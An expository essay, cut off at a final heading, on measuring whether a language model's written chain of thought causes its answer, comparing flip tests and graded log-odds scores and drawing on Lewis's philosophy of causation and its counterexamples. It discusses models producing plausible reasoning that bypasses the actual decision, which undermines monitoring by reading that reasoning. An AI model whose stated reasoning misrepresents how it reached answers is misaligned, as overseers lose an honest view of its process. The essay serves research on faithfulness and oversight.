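# Graded influence and overdetermination in tests of whether written reasoning causes a model's answer

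## Answer flips, answer probabilities and redundant causes

A large language model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. This text is in ordinary language and appears to show how the model reached its answer, so people who want to supervise these systems have begun to read it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, notes the growing interest in this kind of monitoring but warns that nothing guarantees that the text matches the process behind the decision.

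Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that an explanation reflect how the model decided, so an explanation written after the answer can qualify. Causal faithfulness, the main concern here, also requires that the answer depend on the text, which must therefore come first. A model may instead work out its answer straight from the prompt and write reasoning that plays no part in it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) depicts this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain of thought. The text can look sensible and agree with the answer whether or not the model takes the shortcut, so researchers can't detect it by reading. They edit the text and see how the answer responds.

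### The flip test on a small sum

Take a simple problem: a hall has six rows of seven chairs, so how many chairs are there? The model first writes a multiplication, 6 × 7 = 42. Then it checks itself with an addition, 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 42. It answers 42. Assume that either line is enough for the model to answer 42, and that with neither line it would answer something else. (A real model hardly needs help with this sum and could get to 42 from the question alone. The example leaves that third route out.)

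A flip test edits the reasoning and counts a step as a cause only if the final answer changes. Suppose a model's reasoning contains a multiplication and an addition that each give 42. Deleting only one of them leaves the answer at 42, because the other remains. Neither line therefore counts as a cause, even though deleting both changes the answer.

A test can also corrupt a step instead of deleting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from a school arithmetic problem in which a girl with five apples buys three more. The edit changes the three to seven and the total from 8 to 12. The model may continue with 8 as if the step were unchanged, point out that the problem said three and restore the 8, or carry the 12 forward. Only the last of these flips the answer. But a model that corrects the error has clearly read the edited line, and it can recover because the problem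 statement also contains the correct number. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that ignored the step or from one that used it but could recover the answer from another source.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the steps that follow the edit or have the model write them again. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect both ways. If the later steps are kept and the last one already computes the answer, changing an early step has little or no effect. In the example, the addition and its result, 42, stay on the page. If the model rewrites the later steps, it may do the addition again.

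In practice, single steps can often be removed without consequence. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and had a judge model produce an answer from what remained. More than 90% of the steps were dispensable in this sense for all four models whose reasoning it examined and at all five difficulty levels. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that editing one step hardly ever had a meaningful effect. It attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model can recover the answer from other steps.

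*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) interprets an answer's low dependence on individual steps as a sign that the reasoning is decorative. It gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a necessity score of 14.1% on 100 examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that a model must label positive or negative. The reasoning may be decorative on this task and redundant on competition problems, since labelling a sentence takes less working. But a flip test that edits one step at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because the answer stays the same whether the edited step is decorative or backed up by another step.

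### From logits to log-odds

The flip test also discards information. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, but the test records only which is most probable. Siegel and colleagues, who edited the questions given to a model and not its reasoning, point out that an edit can count as relevant when it raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, while an edit that raises it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant.

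The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each candidate. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If *z* stands for a logit, and 42 counts as a single candidate, then

$$P(42) = \frac{e^{z_{42}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates, 42 included. Suppose there are only three: 42 with a logit of 5, 48 with a logit of 2, and 36 with a logit of 1. Their probabilities come out at about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

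A graded score puts the result of an edit on a continuous scale. Write *p* for the probability of the original answer before the edit and *q* for its probability afterwards. Three versions of the score are in use:

- The probability drop is *p* − *q*.
- The log-probability drop is ln *p* − ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm. *LIFT* uses this one.
- The log-odds drop is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers together.

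Log-odds have a close relation to the logits. With softmax probabilities, the log-odds of 42 equal its own logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its rivals:

$$\ln\frac{P(42)}{1-P(42)} = z_{42} - \ln\sum_{j \neq 42} e^{z_j}$$

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives this and warns of a trap in the vocabulary, since statisticians call the log-odds function "logit" while machine-learning researchers use "logits" for the scores that go into the softmax. It follows that if one logit falls by some amount and the others stay put, the log-odds fall by exactly that amount, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove. Probability and log-probability do not behave like this. Here is the same fall of 1 in the logit of 42, from two starting points, with the two rivals unchanged:

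| Logit of 42 | Probability of 42 | Probability drop | Log-probability drop | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 93.6% to 84.4% | 9.2 points | 0.104 | 1 |
| 10 to 9 | 99.95% to 99.88% | 0.08 points | 0.0008 | 1 |

The lower row shows saturation, the state in which further support for an answer barely changes the measured quantity. In a more extreme example from Wang and colleagues, going from 99% to 99.9999% requires a logit to rise by 9.22, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a network's internal values, also criticize probabilities because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one point or by forty, depending on the starting value. They recommend continuous measures for exploratory work, and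 most trust the difference between the logits of competing answers.

Changes in log-odds can still be ambiguous. Deleting a line of reasoning can shift all the logits, so the log-odds of 42 may fall because its logit fell or because the logit of 48 rose.

In the chairs example, deleting the multiplication leaves 42 as the top answer but may lower its probability slightly, a change that the graded score detects and the flip test misses. This difference matters most when flips are rare. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) computes both kinds of measure for models that take images as well as text. Its flip-based score can mark an explanation as unfaithful only when the top answer changes, so with few flips nearly every explanation passes. Its continuous score can still register shifts in the model's scores when the top answer stays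 the same.

### Lewis's test and where it fails

The flip test resembles an older philosophical account of causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis made this into a precise theory in *Causation* (1973). For two events that actually happened, the effect depends causally on the cause if the effect would not have occurred without the cause. To decide whether it would have occurred, Lewis considers the possible situations where the cause is missing that are otherwise most like the actual one. A researcher who deletes a line and runs the model again is producing such a situation.

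Lewis holds that dependence of this kind is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Under his full definition, one event causes another if a series of events links them, each dependent on the one before. People often reduce the theory to "without the cause, no effect", which is the flip test.

The simple test fails in the chairs example. Without the multiplication, the model would still have answered 42, so the answer does not depend on the multiplication. The same is true of the addition. *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence*, Bernstein's overview of this literature, describes a parallel case in which two children, Billy and Suzy, each throw a rock at a window. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the simple test implies that nothing caused the window to break, a result Bernstein calls unacceptable. The result is no more acceptable for the model, because the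 two lines are by assumption the only sources of 42, yet neither counts as a cause under the test.

Lewis's chains do not help either if the two lines lead to the answer in parallel. The addition would still have supplied 42 if any one event inside the model between the multiplication and the answer had not occurred.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a chain as sufficient if putting it in place produces the correct answer, and a step as necessary if the correct answer requires it. By these definitions, the reasoning about the chairs is sufficient but contains no necessary step. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same structure inside a network as an OR gate, a component that switches on if either of two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, corrupting one changes nothing. Repairing either input when both are corrupted restores the behaviour,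 so an experiment run in that direction finds both inputs.

Lewis added probabilities to the theory to cover a world governed partly by chance. In that version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains, an effect depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. This is close to a graded score, and if a model samples its answer from the softmax probabilities, the probability of 42 is the chance that it will answer 42. But the multiplication still fails the test, because deleting it while the addition remains on the page lowers the chance of 42 only slightly.

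### Overdetermination, preemption and trumping

Lewis returned to these cases in *Causation as Influence* (2000), where he tried to repair the theory by looking at how changes in the way a cause occurs change the effect. His vocabulary is useful whether or not the repair works. He calls it redundant causation when two or more candidate causes were each enough for the effect, so that the effect depends on no single one of them.

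Overdetermination is redundant causation in which the candidates have an equal claim to be causes, as when two rocks strike a window at the same instant. Lewis set such cases aside in 1973 and again in 2000 because he thought people have no clear opinion about what to say about them.

Preemption is redundant causation in which one candidate cause produces the effect and the other is only a backup. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks the glass and Billy's passes through the empty frame.

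Trumping is preemption in which the backup's process also runs to completion but another cause overrides it. For example, suppose a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same time. The soldiers hear both, but they advance because of the major, since they obey the senior officer.

Usage varies. Some writers say "overdetermination" for every kind of redundancy, and Bernstein notes a dispute over whether trumping belongs with preemption at all.

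The sum about the chairs could be any of the three cases. The model might draw on both lines equally. It might copy 42 from the addition and use the earlier line only when the addition is missing. Or it might use both lines but follow the later one whenever they disagree. Deleting one line gives 42 in all three cases, but they support different conclusions about faithfulness. If the model draws on both lines, both belong in an account of why it answered 42. If it copies from the addition, the multiplication didn't affect this answer, though it would have if the addition had been missing.

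A graded score may detect redundant causes better than a flip does, because backups in real networks tend to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this in attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. When researchers disable a head that was raising the score of the right answer, other heads increase their own contribution but only partly make up the loss, replacing about 70% of it in one study. A continuous measure can detect the remaining 30% even where the answer never flips. But a researcher who did not know about the backup would mistake that 30% for the head's whole contribution, and so underestimate it by a factor of more than three. The same problem arises with written steps that back each other up. A graded score might reveal the redundant steps, or it might be so small that researchers conclude the steps contribute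 little.

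## Lewis's account of causation as influence

A graded score gives more detail than a flip test because it records how probable the answer 42 was, not only whether the model gave it. Lewis made a similar change to his theory of causation in *Causation as Influence*. His earlier theory was based on whether the effect would have happened without the cause. The new one also takes into account when and how the effect would have happened if the cause had been different. He reached the final definition by repairing simpler proposals, and each repair shaped it.

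### Late preemption and fragile events

In Lewis's version of the rock-throwing case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's again arrives first. Her throw, not his, clearly caused the bottle to shatter, but it would have shattered even without her throw.

Lewis's chains of dependence can handle an easier version, in which Billy holds on to his rock because he sees Suzy throw. Once her rock is in the air, Billy will not throw, so the shattering depends on her rock in flight, which depends on her throw. Lewis calls this early preemption. If Billy also throws, the chain breaks, because the bottle would still shatter if Suzy's rock were removed at any point in its flight. Billy's rock is already on its way. This is late preemption, where only the effect itself stops the backup process from finishing.

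In the 1980s Lewis tried to solve this problem by comparing the original case with one in which Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy is absent. There the shattering depends on her throw. Since the two processes match, Lewis counted her throw as a cause in the original case too. He later gave up this approach because of trumping. When a major overrides a sergeant's order, the sergeant's order still runs its full course, just as it would if he had been the only one giving orders, so the comparison would wrongly make the sergeant a cause.

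Another solution is to say that without Suzy's throw there would have been a different shattering, slightly later and from a different rock. Philosophers call an event fragile if a small change in its time or manner would make it a different event. If the shattering is fragile, it depends on Suzy's throw and not on Billy's.

Lewis thinks it is sometimes right to count a changed event as a different event. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death. Usually, though, people are less strict. Lewis describes postponing a seminar talk from October to December, instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Someone who talks this way can't also hold that a delay of a fraction of a second creates a new event. And there is no fact about how long a delay would be enough to create one, because nobody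 has ever had to decide.

In 1998, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. This avoids the question of whether the later shattering would have been the same event. Suzy's throw made the shattering happen sooner and Billy's did not, so only Suzy's is a cause.

Lewis and Paul both preferred to replace "later" with "at a different time", because otherwise an event that hastens an effect would count as a cause but one that delays it would not. Lewis accepted that delaying an effect can be a way of causing it. He said that the doctors who treated Kelly's wounds so that he would live to be hanged were joint causes of the death he died. Lewis then included differences in the manner of the effect as well as its time, because he saw nothing special about time.

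This still assumes a difference between an event happening differently and not happening at all. To avoid the assumption, Lewis introduced the term "alteration" for a precisely specified variant of an event, differing in time or manner. He leaves open whether an alteration is the same event or a substitute for it. The effect depends on the cause if, without the cause, the exact alteration that occurred would not have.

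### The definition of influence

Lewis had now made the description of the effect more precise, but the phrase "without the cause" was still unclear. The smallest change that removes Suzy's throw might replace it with an almost identical one, with the rock slightly to the left. The bottle would then shatter almost exactly as it did, so her throw would seem to make hardly any difference. People normally imagine that the throw vanishes and nothing like it takes its place. Lewis could have written that into the theory, but he chose to consider many alterations of the cause instead.

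Let C and E be two distinct events that actually happened. According to *Causation as Influence*, C influences E if and only if three conditions hold:

- C has a substantial range of different alterations, C₁, C₂ and so on, which are not too distant and include the actual one.
- E has a range of alterations, E₁, E₂ and so on, and these are not all alike.
- The two ranges match up, so that C₁ would have brought E₁, C₂ would have brought E₂, and likewise for the rest.

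C influences E if the function from alterations of C to alterations of E is not constant over the range. Lewis compares this to finding out how an unfamiliar machine works by wiggling one part at a time and watching which other parts move.

The alterations of E need not resemble those of C, and nothing has to travel from one event to the other. Two possible outcomes are enough for influence, so the older kind of dependence, in which the effect happens with the cause and not without it, is a special case. A flip test that deletes a line checks for this special case, because it makes one alteration and sorts the results into two outcomes. Changing the total in the line from 42 to 48, 36 or 40 would test several alterations.

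Lewis does not say how large a "substantial range" must be, and Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, presents a case in which the range seems too small. Under the laws of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six that evening. If Merlin could have turned the prince into a possum instead, his choice of spell influences what happens at midnight. But suppose he has only one spell and can cast it only at noon. His only alternative is to cast nothing, in which case Morgana's spell turns the prince into a frog anyway. Merlin's spell then has no influence on what happens at midnight, although it is still the cause.

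Lewis might reply that we can suppose Merlin casting a spell he was unable to cast, since Lewis allows similar impossible-seeming suppositions elsewhere. That would preserve the verdict, but the range would then depend less on what could have happened. Collins cites further counterexamples from Michael Strevens.

Without the limit to "not-too-distant" alterations, Billy's throw would also have influence, because if he had thrown much earlier, his rock would have arrived first and the shattering would have been different. In a footnote to the longer 2004 version of *Causation as Influence*, Lewis excludes such alterations as too distant when the question is whether Suzy or Billy was the cause. He hopes that the vagueness of the phrase matches the vagueness of the word "cause".

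One of Lewis's examples supports the idea that a vague theory suits a question to which people have no settled answer. A fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it, and people hesitate over whether the catch saved the window. If they take seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall or smashed through it, the catch helped to save the window, but if they find this too far-fetched, the window was never in danger.

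Graded influence suits the rock-throwing case less well, because nobody doubts that Suzy's throw was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lewis needs some measure of distance, since changes to Suzy's throw seem to count when similar changes to Billy's do not. Williamson (2019), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, an article in an undergraduate journal, suspects that the account is circular, because it may be impossible to decide which differences in the effect are large enough to count without already knowing the cause. Experimenters who edit a model's reasoning also have to choose a range of edits, and those who choose different ranges may disagree about whether the same line caused the answer.

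### Why Suzy and the major have more influence

Lewis compares the two throws by changing one and holding the other fixed. If Suzy throws a heavier rock, throws a little sooner, or aims at the neck of the bottle instead of the side, the shattering changes. The same changes to Billy's throw leave the shattering almost exactly as it was. Collins adds that the shattering depends on how Suzy throws only as long as her rock is fast enough to beat Billy's and her aim is good enough to hit the bottle.

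This comparison works even if removing Suzy's throw would make little difference. Suppose Billy's rock is almost identical to hers and only an instant behind it. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered in nearly the same way at nearly the same time, so Paul's test would show only a tiny delay. But a small change in Suzy's aim would still make an obvious difference.

The same procedure deals with the sergeant and the major who both shout "Advance!" If the major had said nothing, the soldiers would have advanced on the sergeant's order. But if the major had shouted "Take cover!" they would have taken cover, and if he had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated. Changing the sergeant's order while the major still shouts "Advance!" makes almost no difference to what the soldiers do.

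In the longer version, Lewis discusses an objection from Simon Keller. In Keller's case, the soldiers are not perfectly obedient, and they know that the sergeant has a better view of approaching danger. The major and the sergeant both shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers retreat because they take the sergeant's order as a sign of danger. If he had shouted anything else, they would have seen no sign of danger and obeyed the major. The sergeant caused the retreat, but changing his order seems to have no effect.

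Lewis replies that we can hold fixed the soldiers' belief that this is a time to obey the sergeant. They would then have followed whatever he shouted, so his order has a great deal of influence after all. The definition permits this because it doesn't require the alterations to be the ones closest to what actually happened. But the verdict now depends on what we hold fixed, since the sergeant has no influence if the soldiers' belief changes along with the order.

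The procedure also helps with the sum about the chairs. Suppose the model copies its answer from the addition and would use the multiplication only if the addition were missing. Changing the addition's total to 48 then changes the answer to 48, while changing the multiplication's total leaves the answer unchanged. The results would be the same if the model read both lines and followed the later one whenever they disagreed. Influence picks out the addition in both cases, but it can't be used to tell whether the multiplication was an unused backup or was read and overridden.

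### How influence comes in degrees

Lewis describes influence as a matter of degree "in a rough and multidimensional way". One event can have more influence than another in several respects:

- how many alterations of the cause there are;
- how far these alterations are from the actual one and from one another;
- how many different alterations of the effect they produce;
- how far apart the alterations of the effect are, on average or at most.

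Lewis doesn't say how to combine the number of alterations that matter and the distance between outcomes into a single amount of influence. A researcher might replace a number in one line of reasoning with ten other numbers and find that each replacement lowers the probability of the original answer by about five percentage points. In another line, nine of the ten replacements might do nothing and the tenth might lower the probability by forty points. More of the alterations matter in the first line, but the outcomes are further apart in the second.

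This limits the resemblance between influence and the graded scores used on chains of thought. The drop in an answer's probability after a line is deleted measures one aspect of the effect under one alteration of the line, which is only part of the pattern Lewis describes. A line could have a small score and still have a lot of influence, as Suzy's throw does when Billy's rock is right behind hers and removing her throw would change little.

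### Spurious causes and small differences

If a theory of causation includes small differences in an effect, too many things may count as causes. The gravity of a distant planet slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock and therefore the way the bottle shatters. The gravity of Billy's rock does the same, so Billy's throw also makes a difference to how the bottle shatters.

Lewis first responds that such differences are small enough to neglect. Just as people say that a box has nothing in it even if it contains a little dust, they may say that Billy's throw made no difference. If someone had a reason to care about such small differences, Lewis thinks it would be right to count everything that makes such a difference as a joint cause.

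Lewis admits that this isn't enough, because the real cause may also make only a small difference. If Billy's rock is almost identical to Suzy's and arrives an instant later, removing her throw may change the shattering no more than removing some spurious causes would. Any threshold high enough to exclude those spurious causes would then exclude Suzy's throw too.

Lewis therefore compares the two throws: Suzy's may make only a small difference to the shattering, but still a much larger one than Billy's. In his view, people treat this large difference of degree as an all-or-nothing contrast between cause and non-cause. If Billy's throw made about as much difference as Suzy's, that would be a good reason to call it a joint cause.

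This breaks the tie between Suzy and Billy, but it doesn't exclude the planet, whose effect may be as large as that of removing Suzy's throw. Looking at many alterations of each cause helps more, because slightly changing Suzy's aim visibly alters the shattering, while slightly moving the planet does not.

Other unwanted causes make substantial differences to their effects. Lewis gives the example of a man who eats dinner and then takes poison, which enters his blood more slowly on a full stomach. The dinner changes the time and manner of his death, but it seems wrong to call it a cause. Collins regards this as a counterexample to the claim that influence is sufficient for causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from Jonathan Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett argues that, according to common sense, the rain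 is a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Lewis has to accept the rain as a cause of the fire because he counts events that delay an effect as causes of it.

Graded scores face the same difficulty. Even a change of punctuation may shift a model's probabilities slightly, so a score above zero does not show that the answer came from the edited step. A large score is better evidence, but the step could still be one that changes how confidently the model answers without being the source of the answer.

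### Funnelling and chains of influence

Influence can also be absent where there is clearly a cause. Lewis takes his example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain to predict what he will do. If she predicted that he would do something else, she would take control of his brain and make him behave as she wanted. But she predicts that he will do what she wants, so she leaves him alone.

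Jones's initial brain state caused his behaviour, since the neuroscientist did nothing. But every alteration of that state would have led to the same behaviour, either through Jones himself or through the neuroscientist's intervention. Lewis calls this pattern of influence funnelling.

He recovers the right answer by adding an intermediate stage. Let C be Jones's initial brain state and E his behaviour. Let D be the situation after the neuroscientist has read his brain and made her decision, when it is too late for her to change it. D combines his brain state at that time with her decision, so it has several alterations:

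| Alteration of D | Can a change in C produce it? | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jones will comply and she stays out (actual) | Already the case | What she wants |
| Jones would stray and she steps in | Yes | What she wants |
| Jones will stray and she stays out | No | Something else |

C influences D, because a different initial brain state would have made her step in. D influences E, because Jones would have behaved differently if he had been about to stray and she had stayed out. But no change in C leads to that combination, since she would have noticed that he was about to stray and stepped in. If *f* maps alterations of C to alterations of D, and *g* maps alterations of D to alterations of E, neither function is constant, but their composition *g*(*f*(C)) is.

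Lewis concedes that no change in Jones's initial brain state could have produced the situation in the last row of the table. He thinks we can suppose it anyway, and D influences E only if we can. C then causes E through a chain in which each event influences the next. Lewis defines causation as a chain of this kind. The definition has the same form as his 1973 one, with influence in place of simple dependence.

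Treating chains of influence as causation has awkward consequences. In an example from Hartry Field, someone leaves a bomb outside a man's door, and the man finds it, snuffs out the fuse and survives. The bomb caused him to put out the fuse, and putting out the fuse caused his survival, so on Lewis's theory the bomb was a cause of his survival. Lewis accepts this with some ambivalence. He points out that historians trace events back through such chains, and that actions often have results nobody intended.

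A chain of thought can have the same structure. Suppose a model writes 6 × 7 = 48, then corrects the mistake and answers 42. The mistake led to the correction and the correction led to the answer, so the mistake is one of the causes of the correct answer. This is a reasonable description of how the text developed, but someone who wants to know which steps supported the answer would not include the mistake.

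### Chance and symmetrical overdetermination

Lewis limits the theory to deterministic laws, under which the earlier state of the world fixes what happens next. He thinks causation in the actual world probably needs an account that involves chance. He had already proposed one in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, but by 1999, when he gave the lectures on influence, he no longer thought raising an effect's probability was enough to count as causing it.

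His reason, in the longer version of *Causation as Influence*, is a case with two unreliable bombs on two planes, Flight 13 and Flight 17. Only the bomb on Flight 13 goes off, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb on Flight 17 made that headline more probable, since the paper would have printed the same words if that bomb had exploded, but it did not cause the headline. Lewis wants to count only increases in the probability of the chain of events that actually produced the effect. He can't put this restriction in a definition of causation without making the definition circular, and he has no other way to state it.

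This matters for graded scores, which measure changes in probability. Once the text is fixed, a model in principle calculates its probabilities deterministically, and chance enters only if it samples the answer. A researcher can therefore treat the probability of 42 as the effect and stay within the limits of Lewis's theory. But showing that a line influenced this probability does not show that it helped to produce the answer, as the second bomb illustrates.

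Lewis also sets aside symmetrical overdetermination, as he had in 1973. He thinks people may say either that each candidate is a cause or that only the combination is, so such cases can't show whether a theory is right.

Lewis had known about the problem since 1958, when, at about seventeen, he proposed a counterfactual account of causation in a term paper for his first philosophy course. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022) reports the objection his teacher, Jerome Shaffer, wrote at the end of the paper. A book rests on a table, and a rope from the ceiling also holds it up. If either support were removed, the book would stay where it is, so neither is a cause on Lewis's account, although Shaffer thought that surely either one was.

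Not everyone agrees that such cases should be set aside. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther use two rocks that hit a window at the same moment as a counterexample to the simple theory, and they consider each throw "arguably a cause".

Lewis does not apply his definition of influence to these cases, but the definition seems to treat them differently. If two rocks hit a window together, changing the weight or aim of either one changes how the glass breaks, so both throws have influence. Changing only the table or only the rope leaves the book in place, so neither support has any influence on where it is. If the effect is simply the answer 42, two lines that are each enough to produce it are like the table and the rope.

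## Whether the amount of influence measures the degree of causation

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis uses degrees of influence to decide that Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter. He also goes further and says that one thing can be "more of a cause" of an effect than another. Researchers who use graded scores take a similar step when they rank the lines of a chain of thought by how far the answer's probability falls without each one. If the multiplication scores 0.3 and the addition 0.1, they would naturally conclude that the multiplication did more to produce 42.

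Influence could be good evidence that something is a cause without measuring how much of a cause it is. Critics of Lewis have looked for cases in which the amount of influence doesn't match the degree of causation.

### Two colliding bullets

Michael Strevens described such a case in 2003, and Goh retells it in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's 'Causation as Influence', and Degrees of Causation* (2020) with two shooters, Sylvie and Bruno. They fire identical lead balls at a jar from identical rifles at the same moment. Bruno aims straight at the jar. Sylvie, who never misses, aims so that her ball will ricochet twice and then hit it. The balls collide in mid-air and, helped by a lucky gust of wind, exactly exchange paths and spin. Sylvie's ball continues along Bruno's line and shatters the jar. Bruno's ball follows Sylvie's longer route and hits nothing, because the jar has already shattered.

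Sylvie's ball broke the jar, so her shot was surely a cause. But if she had fired a millisecond earlier or aimed one degree to the left, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have gone straight on. Since both balls travel at the same speed, his would have hit the jar at the same instant and in the same way as hers did. Her shot therefore has no direct influence on the shattering. Bruno's shot has a lot, because the jar breaks differently if he changes his timing or his aim.

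Lewis also accepts chains of influence, but Strevens argued that there is no chain here either. If Sylvie's ball had been in a slightly different place just before the collision, it would have missed Bruno's and the jar would have shattered as it did. The stage after the collision does not provide a link either, because if Sylvie had fired differently, Bruno's ball would have been exactly where hers was. The balls are identical, and Lewis does not count whose ball it is as part of the event.

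Sungho Choi replied in 2005 that Strevens had considered the wrong changes. Suppose Sylvie's ball had been heavier, or a different shape, just before the collision. The air would have had no time to push it off course, so the balls would still have collided, but the collision and the shattering would have gone differently. Her shot therefore influences the state of her ball at that moment, which in turn influences the shattering. Choi found another chain through the ball after the collision. If Sylvie had fired a ball with a different surface or electrical charge, it would still have hit Bruno's, and the ball on its way to the jar would have had that surface or charge. How that ball flies influences how the jar breaks.

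On Choi's account, Lewis's theory correctly counts Sylvie's shot as a cause. But the links in the chain that runs through the ball after the collision depend on different properties of the ball. The shot can change the ball's surface and charge, while what happens to the jar depends on the ball's mass, shape and path, so no change passes from the shot to the jar.

Written reasoning could pass the same test just as easily. The wording of the multiplication might affect the wording of the addition, and the number in the addition might determine the answer. The multiplication would then count as a cause of the answer even if no edit to it could change the answer.

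Goh adds a variant that blocks Choi's reply. Each ball can detect and destroy any ball that isn't intrinsically like itself. If Sylvie's ball had a different mass, shape, surface or charge, Bruno's would destroy it and hit the jar as before. This breaks both chains, and Lewis's theory again implies that Sylvie's shot was not a cause at all.

### Goh's weaker-link argument

Even if Choi is right about the original case, that leaves open how much of a cause each shot was. Goh thinks Sylvie's was at least as much a cause as Bruno's. "Because Sylvie fired" explains the broken jar as well as "because Bruno fired" does, and someone who knew about either shot could predict the damage. If the jar had been valuable, a judge would probably divide the liability equally.

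Someone might still favour Bruno, because the jar would have broken in exactly the same way without Sylvie's shot but later and differently without his. It also broke just as he intended. Goh tests these considerations on another case, in which two assassins poison a president's coffee. The first poison would cause heart failure, and the second would cause respiratory failure a little later. The poisons neutralise each other, but the president is allergic to something else in the first. She dies of respiratory failure at exactly the time the second poison would have killed her.

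Her death would have been the same without the first poison, but without the second she would have died earlier and of heart failure. Her death also matches the second assassin's plan. Yet the first poison killed her. Lewis would count the second assassin as a cause too, since he accepts that delaying an effect can be a way of causing it, but that does not explain why the first should be the lesser cause. A deletion test would go wrong here in the same way, showing no effect for the poison that killed her and a clear effect for the other.

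To find out how Lewis's theory ranks the shooters, Goh counts the kinds of change that make a difference at each link:

| Route | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno's shot directly to the jar | 4 (timing, direction, mass, shape) | none |
| Sylvie's shot to the jar through her ball before the collision | 6 (timing, direction, mass, shape, surface, charge) | 2 (mass, shape) |
| Sylvie's shot to the jar through the ball after the collision | 2 (surface, charge) | 4 (time, place, mass, shape) |

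Lewis doesn't explain how to combine the links of a chain into one amount. Goh argues that the weaker link determines the amount, and supports this with two stories. In one, a colonel is testing a recruit. If the recruit presses a button before a deadline, a gunman shoots a prisoner. If he doesn't, the colonel shoots the prisoner at the same moment. The recruit presses the button. Nothing he could have done with the button would have changed the prisoner's death, so any causal connection has to run through the gunman. The link from the gunman to the death is strong, but the link from the button to the gunman is weak, because the button can only affect whether he fires.

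Now suppose the gunman could have chosen among many rifles, each of which kills in a different way. This strengthens the strong link, but the recruit doesn't seem any more of a cause of the death. Suppose instead that the recruit had another button that would have stopped the gunman. This strengthens the weak link, and Goh thinks it makes pressing the original button seem more of a cause. Goh reaches the same conclusion about the other story, which involves a drinking binge, a quarrel and a divorce, and in which the weak link comes second.

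By this rule, each of Sylvie's routes is worth two and Bruno's is worth four. Lewis's theory therefore ranks her shot as less of a cause than his, although hers seems to be at least as much of a cause.

The numbers are rough, because timing counts as one kind of change but covers any number of milliseconds, and someone could split shape into length and width. Goh admits that a defender of Lewis may find more kinds of change to Sylvie's shot, but expects to find matching ones for Bruno's, such as the length of his rifle barrel. The choice of rule matters more, because averaging the two links instead of taking the weaker one would give Sylvie's route through her ball before the collision a value of four, the same as Bruno's. The case for the weaker-link rule rests on how people react to two invented stories, and those reactions may not be very stable. Still, we can compare the two shots without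 counting, because small changes alter the shattering when made to Bruno's shot but not when made to Sylvie's.

### Why a fixed threshold does not help

A defender of Lewis could give up degrees of causation. Anything with more than a certain amount of influence would be a cause, and any further influence would make no difference. Sylvie and Bruno would both pass the threshold, so neither would be more of a cause than the other.

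Goh gives two reasons for rejecting this. One is that people ordinarily treat causation as a matter of degree. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people's causal judgments are graded, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that the law also treats causation as graded. In a 1986 American asbestos case, manufacturers shared liability according to how far each one's products had caused the plaintiffs' disease. This is decent evidence about how people use the word "cause", though courts also have practical reasons to divide liability. Lewis can hardly dismiss it, because he too writes as though causation comes in degrees.

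Goh's other reason is that no threshold seems to work. The real cause in one preemption case may have very little influence, and the idle backup in another may have more influence than that cause. Any fixed threshold would then either exclude the real cause or count the backup as a cause. The threshold could vary from case to case, but Goh can't see what principle would set it.

This second reason applies equally to graded scores. Suppose researchers count a line as a cause if deleting it lowers the answer's probability by at least two percentage points. If a model gives its answer a probability of 99.95%, that probability may stay above 99% after a line the model used is deleted, so the line would not count as a cause. On a harder question, where two answers are equally likely, changing the punctuation might move the probability by three points, which would be enough to count.

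### Idle backups with influence

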